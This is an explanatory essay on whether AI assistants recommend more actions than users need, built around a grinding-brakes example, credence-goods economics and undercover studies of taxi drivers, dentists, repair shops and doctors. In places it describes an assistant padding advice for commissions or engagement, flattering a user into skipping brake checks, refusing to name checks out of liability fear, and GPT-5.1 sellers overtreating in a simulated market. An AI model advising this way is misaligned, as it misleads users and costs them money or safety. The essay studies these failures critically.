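# Do AI assistants recommend more than users need? Usage and engagement incentives, and how to measure the excess

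## What does it mean for an assistant to recommend more than a user needs?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are programs that answer questions, and some can also carry out tasks. People now ask them about repairs, money, law and health, questions they would once have taken to a professional. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports that about 230 million people a week ask about health, according to *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of patients who could consult a chatbot before seeing a doctor. Even advice that is entirely true can lead people to buy things, book services or get tests they don't need, and they usually have trouble noticing.

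Suppose a driver writes that her car has started to grind at the front whenever she brakes, and asks what she should have checked. The assistant recommends five checks: the thickness of the front brake pads, the surface of the brake discs, the exhaust mountings, the engine's compression and the battery. A good mechanic with no stake in the bill would recommend checking only the pads and discs, because a noise that occurs only during braking probably comes from the brakes, and nothing in her message suggests a problem with the exhaust, engine or battery. The list looks reasonable to her partly because garages do perform all five checks.

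### Need, and two ways to miss it

A user's *need* is the set of actions that a well-informed adviser acting only for the user would recommend, given what could be known at the time. *Over-recommendation* means advising an action outside that set, and *under-recommendation* means failing to advise an action inside it. Both terms apply equally to human advisers and assistants.

"Acting only for the user" includes caring about the user's money, time and peace of mind, so a check isn't needed just because it might turn something up. Economists who study repair and medicine use a similar standard. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) describe a mechanic who replaces more parts than the car requires. They call this *overtreatment* because the extra work benefits the customer by less than it costs. They distinguish it from *overcharging*, where the mechanic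 bills for a filter he never changed. Over-recommendation happens earlier than either, when the assistant advises the battery test, even if the driver ignores the advice.

People who describe the same symptom can have different needs. A driver about to tow a caravan over a mountain pass may need a check that someone who drives to the shops does not. Competent mechanics also disagree about borderline items, and one might well add the wheel bearing to the list. The set of needed items therefore has no sharp boundary, but the battery is still clearly outside it.

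An unnecessary recommendation does not make up for a missing one. Suppose a driver needs her brake pads and discs checked, and an assistant recommends checking the pads and the battery. She would pay for a pointless battery test and drive away with scored discs, but counting recommendations would miss both errors because she needed two checks and was advised to get two.

### Why hindsight is a poor judge

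Suppose the garage measures the brake pads, finds plenty of material left, and then traces the grinding noise to a pebble wedged behind the disc shield. The driver still needed the pad check, because worn pads were a likely and dangerous explanation when she asked. Now suppose the garage also tests the battery and happens to find a failing cell. She may be glad to know, but she didn't need the test, because a grinding noise under braking gave no reason to check the battery.

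Anthem, an American insurer, ran into this problem on a large scale when it tried to discourage unnecessary emergency visits by refusing to pay if the final diagnosis turned out not to be an emergency. *Analysis of a Commercial Insurance Policy to Deny Coverage* (2018) found that, if every commercial insurer did the same, nearly one in six emergency visits by commercially insured adults could go unpaid. But patients have to decide whether to go based on their symptoms, before they have a diagnosis, and most of the symptoms that bring people in could turn out to be harmless. *Concordance in Medical Urgency Classification of Discharge Diagnoses and Reasons for Visit* (2024), which covers 190.7 million adult visits in the United States in 2018 and 2019, also stresses this uncertainty on arrival, for clinicians as well as patients.

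People find it hard to judge this way even when someone sets the problem out for them. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles, along with their outcomes. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but across five studies they still rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good. Anyone who grades an assistant's advice after learning what the garage found will probably make the same mistake.

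Results are still useful as evidence, especially in large numbers. If a thousand drivers with grinding brakes have their batteries tested and the tests almost never find a problem, an adviser can expect the same for the next such driver. But one negative result is very weak evidence about whether that particular check was needed.

### Why the driver cannot tell

Even with the bill, the garage's report and the car to listen to, she mostly won't be able to work out whether she needed all five checks.

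Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson made the basic division in 1970 and restated it in *Advertising as Information* (1974). Buyers can judge "search qualities", such as the style of a dress, by inspection before they pay. They can judge "experience qualities", such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only afterwards. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which are "expensive to judge even after purchase" (quoted in *Credence Services*, Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton, 2014).

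The term *credence good* has since come to cover two different problems. Some economists apply it to tuna caught without harming dolphins, where the shopper knows what she wants but cannot see whether she got it. Dulleck and colleagues apply it to repairs and medical treatment, where the customer can observe the result but does not know what she needed. The second sense is the useful one here because advice raises the same problem. In that sense, a credence good is a good or service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether she needed it.

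*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains why a customer can't tell from the result whether he was sold more than he needed. If a small adjustment would fix a car, a whole new engine would too, and the owner can observe only whether the problem is still there. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (2001) gives a similar example, in which new brake shoes work equally well whether the old ones were faulty or the mechanic replaced them too early. It also notes that a later toothache doesn't prove the dentist skipped necessary treatment, since the tooth may have been sound at the last check-up.

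So outcomes can mislead about both errors, though too much advice is probably harder to notice than too little. A driver who got too little may still hear the grinding, while one who got too much has a quiet car and every reason to be pleased with the assistant that sent her to the mechanic.

Asking other customers is of limited help. Lantzy and colleagues analysed 158 Yelp reviews from the Washington area and found more unsupported claims in reviews of doctors and mechanics than in reviews of hair stylists, masseuses and house cleaners. The sample is small and from one city, but the problem is general, because reviewers can report how long they waited but usually don't know whether a service such as a compression test was needed.

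Users can judge plenty of advice for themselves, such as a keyboard shortcut within seconds or a recipe by dinner time. Most products also combine different kinds of qualities, as Lantzy and colleagues note. At a garage, a driver can look up the price of a compression test beforehand and judge the mechanic's punctuality on the day. Whether her engine needed the test remains a credence quality for her, but a mechanic could judge that for his own car. Much advice has credence qualities because people seek it on subjects they don't know well enough to judge. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models customers who lack the expertise to assess the service they need, either before or after getting it. Someone who asks an AI assistant about a symptom is in much the same position.

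### What counts as an action

Garage checks are an easy example because each has a price. An assistant can also recommend buying something (new brake pads), seeing a professional, or having a medical or technical test. If it works as an agent, carrying out tasks itself, it can propose a further step of its own, such as collecting quotes from six garages when two would do. Any assistant can also propose continuing the conversation, for instance by ending its answer with an offer to draw up a maintenance plan for the whole car. All of these are actions because each requires something of the user, if only a minute.

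That last kind of action adds most directly to *engagement*, the measured use of a product: messages, time, return visits and accepted suggestions. Not all engagement is excess. If the driver had written only "my car makes a noise", a good adviser would have asked when it happens, and her reply would have added to the message count. She would have needed that exchange, so an assistant that skipped it to keep the conversation short would have under-recommended.

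Anyone who scores answers also has to decide what counts as a recommendation. "Exhausts can rattle too" is a remark, while "Have the exhaust looked at while you're there" is a recommendation. "If the pads and discs turn out fine, have the wheel bearing checked" is a conditional recommendation, and quite possibly one that the disinterested mechanic would make. Many phrases in real answers fall somewhere between a remark and a recommendation.

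### Flattery, advertising and fear of blame

Over-recommendation is different from flattery, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the driver adds that she is sure it's only dust and would rather not go to a garage. An assistant that agrees and congratulates her on knowing her car has flattered her but recommended too little, which with brakes is a worse mistake than recommending too much. If it instead scolds her for neglecting the car and prescribes all five checks, it has over-recommended without flattering her.

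An assistant can show open advertising alongside good advice. For example, it names the pads and the discs, and below the answer is a box, clearly marked as an advertisement, for a local garage's battery service. The driver can see that somebody paid for the box, and she can allow for the motive Nelson ascribes to a producer who advertises, which is to sell more of his product. She has no such warning with advice, because she assumes it is meant to help her. If the assistant moves the battery test from the box into its list of checks, it has recommended more than she needs, whether or not anyone paid for the placement.

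Caution against legal blame is harder to separate, because it can produce real excess. An assistant might add checks of the exhaust and engine so that nobody can later accuse its maker of missing something. The same caution might instead lead it to say that it is not a mechanic, which adds no action, or to refuse to name any check, which leaves the driver with less than she needs. The battery test offers little protection against a lawsuit over brakes, so if it appears on the list, the cause is probably something else.

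Chen and colleagues randomised access to a chatbot across more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital. The chatbot attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, yet it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Access raised the share of visits that included a test by 2.7 percentage points, from 23%, and lowered the share that ended in a prescription by 4.6 points, from 87%. They attribute the pattern to developers' fear of liability, because a drug recommendation can bring a lawsuit, whereas patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. That is plausible, and OpenAI's published guidelines do list protecting the company from legal harm among their aims. But the experiment varied who could use the chatbot, not how its makers had instructed or trained it, so it measures the effect on care, and the explanation for the advice remains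 an inference.

### Three claims that need separate proof

People who complain that assistants "upsell" tend to claim at once that the assistant recommends too much, that an incentive makes it do so, and that the incentive is engagement. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, and the second can be true even if the third is false.

To show that an assistant recommends too much, we have to compare its recommendations with what users need. A rise in recommendations isn't enough, because the earlier level may have been too low. The additional tests in the Chinese hospital may have been worthwhile, and Chen and colleagues say they do not try to determine whether patients benefited overall.

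Showing that somebody profits from the excess doesn't prove that an incentive caused it. Suppose that the *operator*, the company that deploys the assistant and gives it standing instructions, earns a commission on every check. The assistant might have listed the same five checks without any commission, perhaps because it learned from web pages that list every possible cause of a noise. To test whether the commission matters, a researcher can change it, keep the driver's message fixed, and see whether the list changes. Excess can even come from concern for others. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play sellers and customers in a simulated repair-style market. In the repeated version of the game, sellers instructed to dislike unequal outcomes overtreated substantially more and almost never undertreated.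 A stylised game between programs is weak evidence of how often real users get excessive advice, but this result does show that we can't infer self-interest from excess alone.

The engagement claim is narrower still, because a sales commission or fear of lawsuits could also lengthen the list, and neither depends on the driver sending another message or coming back. A company might well find that drivers who were given five checks returned more often than drivers who were given two, but this could simply be because people with more errands have more questions. To show that an engagement incentive added the battery test, one would need evidence that the assistant's training or instructions rewarded use, and that the assistant recommends the test less often without that reward.

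## Why would an adviser who gains from extra actions recommend too many?

The reason is roughly that extra actions earn the adviser money, but customers know this too. If a driver expects a garage to sell her work she doesn't need, she can go elsewhere or leave the car unrepaired, so a garage that wants her business has a reason to reassure her. An adviser's gain from extra actions therefore doesn't always lead to excess. Dulleck and Kerschbamer built the standard model of when it does.

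### Two problems and two repairs

In the model, a car has either a minor problem or a major one. A cheap repair fixes only the minor problem, while a full repair fixes both. The owner knows how common each problem is, but not which one she has. Events run in this order:

1. A mechanic posts a price for each repair.
2. The owner sees the prices and decides whether to visit him.
3. He examines the car and learns which problem it has.
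4. He recommends a repair, carries one out and bills her.
5. She finds out whether the car works.

The car owner learns which repair she needed only if the car still doesn't work afterward, which happens when she had the major problem and got the cheap repair.

How the mechanic can cheat the customer depends on whether two conditions hold. *Verifiability* means that she can check which repair he carried out, for example by asking him to put the old parts in the boot, though she still can't check whether she needed it. *Liability* means that he must do enough to fix the problem, as a warranty might require.

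The basic model also assumes that all customers have the same odds of a major problem and value a working car equally. Once a customer has had a diagnosis, she has to go through with the repair, which makes sense if the mechanic must open the gearbox to diagnose it and opening it again for a separate repair would be wasteful. The mechanic always diagnoses correctly, can serve any number of customers, and chooses the right repair if the wrong one would earn him the same. Customers also know his costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call "obviously a very strong assumption".

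### Why the full repair sells too often

Suppose half the customers have the minor problem. The cheap repair costs the mechanic 2 and sells for 4, the full repair costs 6 and sells for 9, and a working car is worth 10 to its owner. Diagnosis is free, and customers can verify which repair they got, but the mechanic has no liability.

His *mark-up*, the price minus his cost for one service, is 2 on the cheap repair and 3 on the full one. He earns an average of 2.5 per customer if he gives them all what they need, and 3 if he sells everyone the full repair. Selling everyone the full repair lowers the customers' average gain from 3.5 to 1, so they lose 2.5 each while he gains 0.5. The remaining 2 is wasted, because half the customers get a repair that costs 4 more to carry out than the one they needed and works no better.

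Now suppose he charges 8 for the full repair. Both mark-ups are then 2, so he earns the same whichever repair he recommends and has no reason to lie. The customers' average gain rises to 4. If he charged 7, the mark-up on the full repair would be only 1, and he would earn the most by selling everyone the cheap repair, leaving half of them with cars that don't work. Equal mark-ups remove the motive to recommend too much or too little, even when the two prices are far apart.

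He seems to lose money by cutting the price to 8, so why would he do it? In the model, customers work out from the posted prices which repair he will push. At 4 and 9, they expect to pay 9 whatever is wrong. A rival could post 7 and 11, a mark-up of 5 on each repair, and his honest customers would also pay 9 on average. They would be no worse off, but he would earn 5 per customer instead of 3. The extra 2 is exactly what the first mechanic wasted. (Customers with the major problem would pay 11 for a car worth 10 to them, which works only because they can't back out after the diagnosis.)

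So even a mechanic without competitors does best with equal mark-ups, as long as customers can infer his motives from his prices. Competition changes who gets the money. With two or more mechanics, mark-ups fall to zero and customers keep the whole gain of 6. Erlei and Meub, whose simulated markets use the same costs, value and odds, calculate how much more a seller with equal mark-ups can offer customers. If every seller insists on earning 1 per customer, one with equal mark-ups can offer an average gain of 5, compared with 3 from a seller who always provides the full repair and 2 from one who always provides the cheap repair.

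### Overtreatment, undertreatment and overcharging

At the original prices of 4 and 9, a selfish mechanic's best fraud depends on which of the two conditions holds.

| Can the customer check which repair she got? | Must the repair fix the car? | What he does | Prices that would keep him honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Sells everyone the full repair | Equal mark-ups |
| Yes | Yes | Sells everyone the full repair | A mark-up on the full repair no higher than on the cheap one |
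| No | Yes | Carries out the right repair but bills everyone for the full one | One price for both repairs |
| No | No | Carries out the cheap repair and bills everyone for the full one | None |

If customers can't check the work, the mechanic has no reason to overtreat them. When he finds a minor problem, he can do the cheap repair, bill for the full one and earn 7, whereas doing the full repair would earn him 3. Customers pay 9 either way, so overcharging hurts them as much as overtreatment does, but overcharging wastes no work. A single price for both repairs removes the motive to lie about which one he did. Under competition that price would be 4, the average cost of giving each customer the right repair.

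With neither protection, customers who paid 9 would lose 4 on average, so nobody would come. Competition could bring the price down to 2, and customers would then accept a cheap repair that works half the time. If more than four in five customers had the major problem, the market would collapse even at that price, because the cheap repair would be worth less on average than it costs.

An assistant's advice is closest to the first row of the table. A driver can read the list of recommended checks and often confirm that the garage carried them out, but she has no guarantee that they will fix the car.

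### Why sellers don't simply price honestly

Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge that their result conflicts with experience. People fear that a garage will sell them an engine when they only need a fuse, even if they can see the new engine and can refuse to pay unless the car runs. In the model, prices would adjust until that fear was groundless. This probably doesn't happen because customers won't pay the same absolute mark-up on a fuse as on an engine. A garage that charged it would have no reason to oversell engines, but its customers would complain to others about the price of its fuses.

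Customers also rarely know what a repair costs the mechanic, so they can't calculate his mark-up. In *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability*, Li, Ouyang and Zhang (2023) find that when an expert's cost of fixing a major problem may be high or low, some minor problems get the expensive treatment even if both verifiability and liability hold. Customers may also ignore mark-ups altogether, as did the copies of GPT-5.1 that played customers for Erlei and Meub, which responded only to price levels.

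Differences between customers can also lead to unnecessary repairs if the mechanic has little competition. For example, owners of old cars may be more likely to have the major problem. The mechanic then earns most by offering two price lists. Customers who probably have the minor problem pay a high mark-up for an honest diagnosis and the right repair. The rest get the full repair at a bargain price without a serious diagnosis, including some who didn't need the full repair. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov (2023), in *Too Much or Too Little?*, also find overtreatment when customers differ mainly in what it costs to serve them properly. Dulleck and Kerschbamer report undertreatment instead when customers differ in how much they value a working car.

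### Second opinions and reputation

If customers can leave after the diagnosis, a mechanic who exaggerates may lose the sale. If the cheap repair is priced at 4 and the full repair at 9, recommending the full repair for a minor problem earns him a profit of 3 when the customer agrees and nothing when she leaves. Recommending the cheap repair earns him a certain profit of 2, so lying pays only if more than two-thirds of customers agree to the full repair.

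But going to another mechanic takes time and money. Suppose a driver is certain that her problem is minor, and a mechanic tells her she needs the full repair. A second mechanic would save her 5 if he turned out to be honest. If 30% of mechanics are honest, the second visit saves her 1.5 on average, so if it costs 2 in time and fees, she should accept the full repair. A driver who was less sure would have even less reason to leave. Where prices can't adjust, mechanics often lie some of the time and customers leave some of the time, which adds the time and fees of repeated diagnoses.

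Cheap second opinions can also lead garages to specialise. Dulleck and Kerschbamer take an example from the economist Asher Wolinsky, in which backyard garages do only minor repairs and certified dealers do all repairs. Drivers with time to spare try the backyard garage first. Its owner has no reason to exaggerate, because a customer who is told she needs a major repair takes her car to the dealer, where she has to pay for a second diagnosis.

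Reputation works only if customers find out what happened, and a needless repair leaves them with a working car and no reason to complain. So a mechanic who worries about his reputation has more reason to avoid doing too little than doing too much. Gossip about prices makes the problem worse, because equal mark-ups would require him to charge a lot for a fuse, and word of that price would hurt his reputation.

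Even fraud that customers discover can go unpunished if both sides know when the relationship will end. Erlei and Meub explain why for a market that lasts 16 rounds. In the last round, the seller has no future business to protect, so he cheats. Customers expect this, so honesty in round 15 can't win their trust for round 16, and he cheats in round 15 as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. The argument is weaker in real life because drivers and mechanics seldom know when their dealings will end. Still, reputation had little effect in a laboratory test with 936 participants by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009).

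### How one adviser can make both errors

In the basic model, a mechanic facing given prices does either too much for everyone or too little for everyone. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows how the same mechanic can do both when customers can come back if their car still doesn't work. Some mechanics in the model are honest and the rest maximise profit. Prices are fixed, with a higher mark-up on the full repair. A customer can make at most two visits, and returning to the same mechanic costs her less than finding a new one.

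An opportunist sells the full repair to customers with a minor problem because it has the higher mark-up. But he sells the cheap repair to customers with a major problem, because its failure brings them back. At the mark-ups in the repair example, he earns 2 from the first visit and 3 from the second, instead of just 3. The customer now knows that he cheated her, but she returns because every mechanic would now recommend the full repair and he is the easiest to reach.

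Customers may knowingly accept all this. Suppose half the mechanics are honest, half the problems are minor, and a broken car is so costly that its owner always wants it fixed. Suppose also that finding a new mechanic costs 2 and returning to the old one costs nothing. If a mechanic recommends the full repair, there is an even chance that he is right. The customer can pay him 9, or leave and spend 9.75 on average. If he recommends the cheap repair, she can accept and spend 8.5 on average, including the risk of a second bill, or leave and again spend 9.75. She does best by accepting either recommendation, so every opportunist can make both errors without being refused.

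Customers can be worse off when more mechanics are honest. This happens when minor problems and honest mechanics are both rare. Customers then distrust a recommendation for the cheap repair and often refuse it, which discourages opportunists from recommending it to people who need a major one. As honest mechanics become more common, customers find the cheap recommendation more believable, and opportunists exploit this by giving it to people who need the major repair.

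The effect can be small, for example when prices and search costs are the same but nine problems in ten are major. If the honest share then rises from 10% to 40%, the formulas in Xu and colleagues imply that opportunists undertreat about 19% of major problems when they make their first recommendation, up from about 4%. The average customer's spending after she has found her first mechanic rises only from 9.08 to 9.20, and it is back down to 9.08 when the honest share is 80%.

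The result that overtreatment and undertreatment coexist is more robust, but it depends on customers returning to the same mechanic. Undertreatment disappears if customers resent the cheating enough to prefer a new mechanic and mechanics can see their history. Deducting the first bill from the second doesn't always eliminate undertreatment, because a cheap recommendation also keeps a suspicious customer from leaving. The main version of the model also takes prices as given, so mechanics can't attract customers by offering equal mark-ups.

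Businesses other than repair shops can also profit from holding back. Xu and colleagues cite work by Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan on matchmaking websites, which have an incentive to provide poor matches because members who are still looking keep paying.

### Advisers who sell nothing themselves

An assistant that recommends a battery test doesn't carry it out, and many human advisers also recommend things that someone else provides. A mortgage broker, for example, recommends a bank's loan, and the bank may pay the broker for it. *How (not) to pay for advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) models a client who chooses between a product and an alternative, such as a simpler product or no purchase. An adviser has information about how well the product suits the client. The client may pay the adviser a fee, and the provider may pay the adviser a commission if the client buys.

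A commission affects borderline cases first. Suppose an adviser cares about his clients, and values a suitable purchase at 4 and an unsuitable one at minus 4. Without a commission, he recommends the product when it is more likely than not to suit the client. With a commission worth 2 to him, he recommends it whenever the chance is better than one in four. Clients with chances between one in four and one in two now get a recommendation they don't need. He still doesn't recommend the product to clients with lower chances, and may sincerely believe he is a good adviser.

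The outcome depends on whether clients see through this, as wary clients do. In the simplest version of the model, the provider and adviser earn the most from wary clients by charging a fixed fee for advice and keeping the product's price low. The provider then gains little by paying for biased recommendations, so these clients can trust the advice and will pay for it.

Trusting clients, whom Inderst and Ottaviani call naive, believe that the advice is unbiased and so underestimate how likely they are to buy. If all clients are naive, the provider does best by raising the product's price and funding a high commission, while the adviser charges no fee. Clients then pay for the seemingly free advice through higher prices and purchases they didn't need. Competition between providers reduces this exploitation, but providers still have little reason to educate naive clients, and even a monopolist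 earns more if they stay naive.

Many real clients seem to be trusting. Inderst and Ottaviani cite a survey of about 6,000 recent buyers of financial services in Europe. More than half thought that advisers or a provider's own staff gave completely independent advice. Only about 5% of those who bought through an adviser or broker said they had paid a direct fee.

Commissions can also correct under-recommendation. Suppose a specialised product suits one client in ten, and finding out whether it suits a particular client costs the same adviser 0.5. Without a commission, he gains 0.4 on average from finding out, so he doesn't investigate and advises everyone against the product. With a commission of 2, he gains 0.6, so he investigates and recommends the product only to the clients it suits. So even wary clients can be better off with an adviser on commission, although the same payment may bias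 his advice in other cases.

Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, add that commissions make advisers respond to suppliers' incentives. In Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, Ottaviani concludes that competition between suppliers through commissions "adds efficiency", at least when advisers also care about their reputations. So a commission doesn't by itself show that the advice is excessive.

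### Which assumptions fail for software

When the adviser is an AI assistant, any profit goes to its operator, so these models apply only if the operator's incentives shape what the assistant recommends. If they do, some of the models' assumptions fit software better than they fit a garage.

Experts have more reason to recommend unnecessary work when they can serve any number of customers. A busy mechanic has less reason to replace an engine needlessly, because he could sell that hour to the next customer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a detour costs a taxi driver almost nothing at quiet times, and they suggest looking for an expert with a long line of waiting customers. An AI assistant can add a battery test to one driver's list without keeping another driver waiting. Spare capacity may also encourage undertreatment. In Xu and colleagues' model, experts undertreat on purpose partly because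 they expect to have room for the customer when she returns.

The cost of the extra action changes more. In the repair example, the full repair cost the mechanic 4 more than the cheap one, so overselling was profitable only if the difference in price was more than 4. An assistant can recommend an extra check by adding a line of text, which costs its operator almost nothing, and the driver pays for the check. If the operator earns a commission of 1 on every check she books, a list of two needed checks brings in 2 and a list of five brings in 5, and nearly all of the difference is profit. Mark-ups would be equal only if the operator earned the same from both lists, for example through a flat fee.

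A flat fee can make short answers more profitable than long ones if longer help costs the operator noticeably more to provide. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe a similar motive in American health plans that charge each member a fixed price, and mention complaints that these plans give cheap treatments to patients who need expensive ones.

The assumption that customers can see the prices fails most clearly. A driver who sees prices of 4 and 9 on the garage wall can guess which repair the mechanic would rather sell. She may not see a commission paid to an assistant's operator, which puts her in the position of the trusting client. The assumption of perfect diagnosis also fails. The assistant has only her description of the noise, so it will recommend some unneeded checks by mistake, and changing how the operator earns money won't prevent those.

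On the other hand, she doesn't have to follow the advice, and she can ask another assistant within seconds. In Xu and colleagues' model, making it easier to consult another expert reduces both errors, but only because some of the other experts are honest. One assistant applies the same policy to millions of people, so asking it again isn't really a second opinion. Asking a rival won't help much either if its operator earns the same commission.

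Scale also makes tiny gains worth having. A mechanic wouldn't risk a customer's goodwill for an average gain of one cent. But OpenAI says 230 million people ask about health each week, and one cent from each would come to $2.3 million a week.

But a single policy is easier to examine than the habits of thousands of mechanics. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) points out that sellers who use language models can write down the model's objective and show it to customers, and that regulators could require this. He also warns that without some regulation, customers may have no good reason to believe these disclosures.

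## How much do paid human experts over-recommend?

When researchers send undercover clients to taxi drivers, dentists and repair shops, usually only a minority of the experts recommend or do something unnecessary. The size of that minority depends a lot on the trade, how much the client seems to know and who is paying. These experts show more restraint than the mechanic in the basic repair model, who sells the full repair to everyone if it earns slightly more.

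### What undercover clients found

Taxi rides are the simplest case, because the passenger only needs to reach an address by a sensible route, and an outsider can check the route afterwards. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 348 taxi rides in Athens. Undercover passengers left the same taxi stand in groups of three, within minutes of each other, for the same destination. One gave only the address, in Greek, as a local would. Another also said he didn't know the city and asked whether the driver knew the place. The third said the same thing in English. Each carried a GPS logger, so the researchers could reconstruct the route and work out the correct fare.

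In *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013), drivers took the two passengers who admitted they didn't know Athens on detours about twice as long as the local's. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017), a survey of such experiments, puts the detours at only roughly 5% of a 13-kilometre ride, which cost the passenger less than a euro. False bills cost more. Drivers overcharged 23% of the foreigners and 6% of the Greek speakers, by about €3 each time.

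Which passengers were cheated, and how, is better evidence of the drivers' motives than the amounts are. Drivers in Athens took the Greek visitor on detours but rarely overcharged him, while they did both to the foreigner. Taxi fares follow the same rules all over Greece, so a Greek visitor doesn't know the streets but probably knows the tariff. Drivers therefore seem to have cheated wherever they thought the passenger wouldn't notice, which they judged from a sentence or two he spoke. If they had mainly worried about complaints or repeat business, the Greek visitor should have fared somewhere between the local and the foreigner on both detours and overcharging.

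An earlier version of the study (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011), based on 174 rides, helps to rule out innocent explanations for the detours, such as avoiding traffic. The detours saved no time, as foreigners' rides took 22 minutes on average and locals' took 21. The drivers also had a clear motive, because they kept the whole fare and, if they didn't own the cab, paid a fixed fee for it. However, the early version found longer detours for passengers in suits, and that result disappeared in the published version, which had twice as many rides. This is a good reason to be cautious about comparisons between small groups of clients in any of these experiments.

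Athens is probably not unusual. Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi compared taxis with Uber and found that taxi drivers drove about 7% farther than necessary on airport routes, and farther still with passengers from out of town. Uber drivers were more likely to detour on airport trips when surge pricing was high and each extra kilometre earned the most.

A taxi passenger's needs are clear, but a dentist has to judge what a patient needs and may honestly get it wrong. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent one patient, always with the same X-ray, to 180 randomly selected Swiss dentists for a check-up. He had a spot of early decay that had not gone through the enamel. Under Swiss guidelines, dentists should not fill such a spot, and four reference dentists agreed, but 50 of the 180 (28%) recommended at least one filling.

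The average estimate for this unnecessary work was 535 Swiss francs, or about $550. Averaged over all 180 visits, that is roughly 150 francs per check-up. An unnecessary filling can also make later decay more likely.

The dentists who wanted to drill each proposed between one and six fillings, and together they named at least 13 different teeth. If they had only been more cautious than the guidelines about one early lesion, most of them should have picked the same tooth. Some probably misread the X-ray and others may have made problems up, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

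Some evidence suggests that money played a part. Dentists who could offer an earlier appointment were more likely to recommend a filling, and the chance fell by more than one percentage point for each extra day of waiting. This is what the theory predicts for an expert with spare capacity. But Gottschalk and colleagues couldn't set how busy each dentist was, and a bad dentist may have more free appointments because patients avoid him. Neither the dentist's general price level nor the number of dentists nearby made a significant difference.

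The experiment randomised what the patient said and wore. On some visits he said that he had uploaded his X-ray to an internet platform and was curious whether its diagnosis would match the dentist's. This did not significantly change the share of dentists who recommended fillings, though it might be expected to worry a dishonest one. On visits where he didn't mention the upload, looking well off reduced unnecessary recommendations, which is hard to explain if dentists were simply targeting patients who could pay.

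Sampling error alone means the true rate for this patient could be anywhere from about 21% to 34%. The rate comes from one man with one tooth that looked tempting to treat, so it isn't the share of Swiss dental work that is unnecessary. The researchers could not test for under-recommendation, because that would have meant leaving a patient without treatment he needed.

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) disabled one of the two memory modules in identical refurbished computers and took them to 61 Austrian repair shops, about a quarter of the country's total. They wanted a fault that no competent expert could misdiagnose, and this one produced a specific error message on the screen. The customer told every shop he needed a bill, and told some of them it was for his insurance. Mentioning insurance raised the average price from €70 to €129.

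About a third of the increase came from unnecessary repairs, and the rest from billing for working time that the shops almost certainly hadn't spent. No shop did unnecessary repairs when the customer seemed to be paying for himself. Mentioning insurance led to over-recommendation because the shops expected the bill to be checked less closely, while the cost of a memory module and the difficulty of fitting it stayed the same.

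Kerschbamer and Sutter also describe an experiment with 400 taxi rides in Athens, where the same trick had a different effect. Passengers who said their employer would reimburse the fare were about 17% more likely to pay too much, but drivers didn't take them on longer detours. Perhaps this is because an employer refunds the money but not the time, so these passengers would still mind a detour.

For the driver with the grinding brakes, the most relevant experiment is probably one by Schneider (2012), who took a car to garages on 91 undercover visits. The car had a loose battery cable, low coolant and a missing tail-light, and he asked for a thorough inspection each time. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that mechanics proposed completely unnecessary repairs on about 30% of visits and missed at least one of the defects on about 80%.

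Under-recommendation was much more common than over-recommendation at these garages. Greed probably doesn't explain most of the missed repairs, since a garage that overlooks a missing tail-light loses an easy sale. Schneider acknowledges that he can't rule out incompetence as a cause of either error. He also varied whether garages could expect repeat business, posing on some visits as a local looking for a regular mechanic and on others as someone about to move away, with boxes in the back of the car. Garages charged him a lower diagnosis fee when he posed as a local, about $38 instead of $60, but their diagnoses were no better and their recommendations were similar.

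Some older figures are much higher than these results. Balafoutas and colleagues cite a US Department of Transportation estimate that more than half of all spending on car repairs goes on unnecessary work. That figure and Schneider's 30% could both be true, because the first is a share of spending and the second is a share of visits. But the smaller undercover studies deserve more weight, because spending data can't show whether a mechanic who replaced a part early was dishonest, careful or mistaken.

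### Does the payment cause the excess?

Most of these experiments varied what the expert believed about the client but not the expert's pay. They show that experts exploit clients' ignorance and inattention when over-recommending is profitable.

China is a good place for experiments that vary doctors' pay, because doctors and hospitals there have long earned money from the drugs they prescribe. *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior* traces this to the early 1980s, when the government began to cut hospital funding and hospitals had to make up the difference with drug sales. Private clinics mostly charge nothing for a consultation and often earn most of their income from what they sell. Like Inderst and Ottaviani's trusting clients, their patients get seemingly free advice and pay for it through the product.

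For *Addressing Antibiotic Abuse in China*, Currie, Lin and Meng (2014) trained undercover patients to describe the same mild, flu-like symptoms to doctors. Some patients said they would buy any drugs elsewhere, so the doctor had nothing to gain from the sale. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to these patients far less often. Currie and her colleagues concluded that financial incentives, rather than pressure from patients, drive much of the overuse.

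Lu (2014) used the same idea to test why doctors tend to prescribe more expensive drugs to insured patients. They might do it for profit, or out of kindness, since an insured patient can get the better drug without paying much for it. Lu randomly told doctors whether the patient had insurance and whether he would buy the drugs from them. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that doctors who expected a cut of the sale wrote prescriptions that were 43% more expensive for insured patients than for uninsured ones. Doctors who expected nothing treated the two groups alike. If kindness had been the reason, they should have prescribed more expensive drugs to insured patients too.
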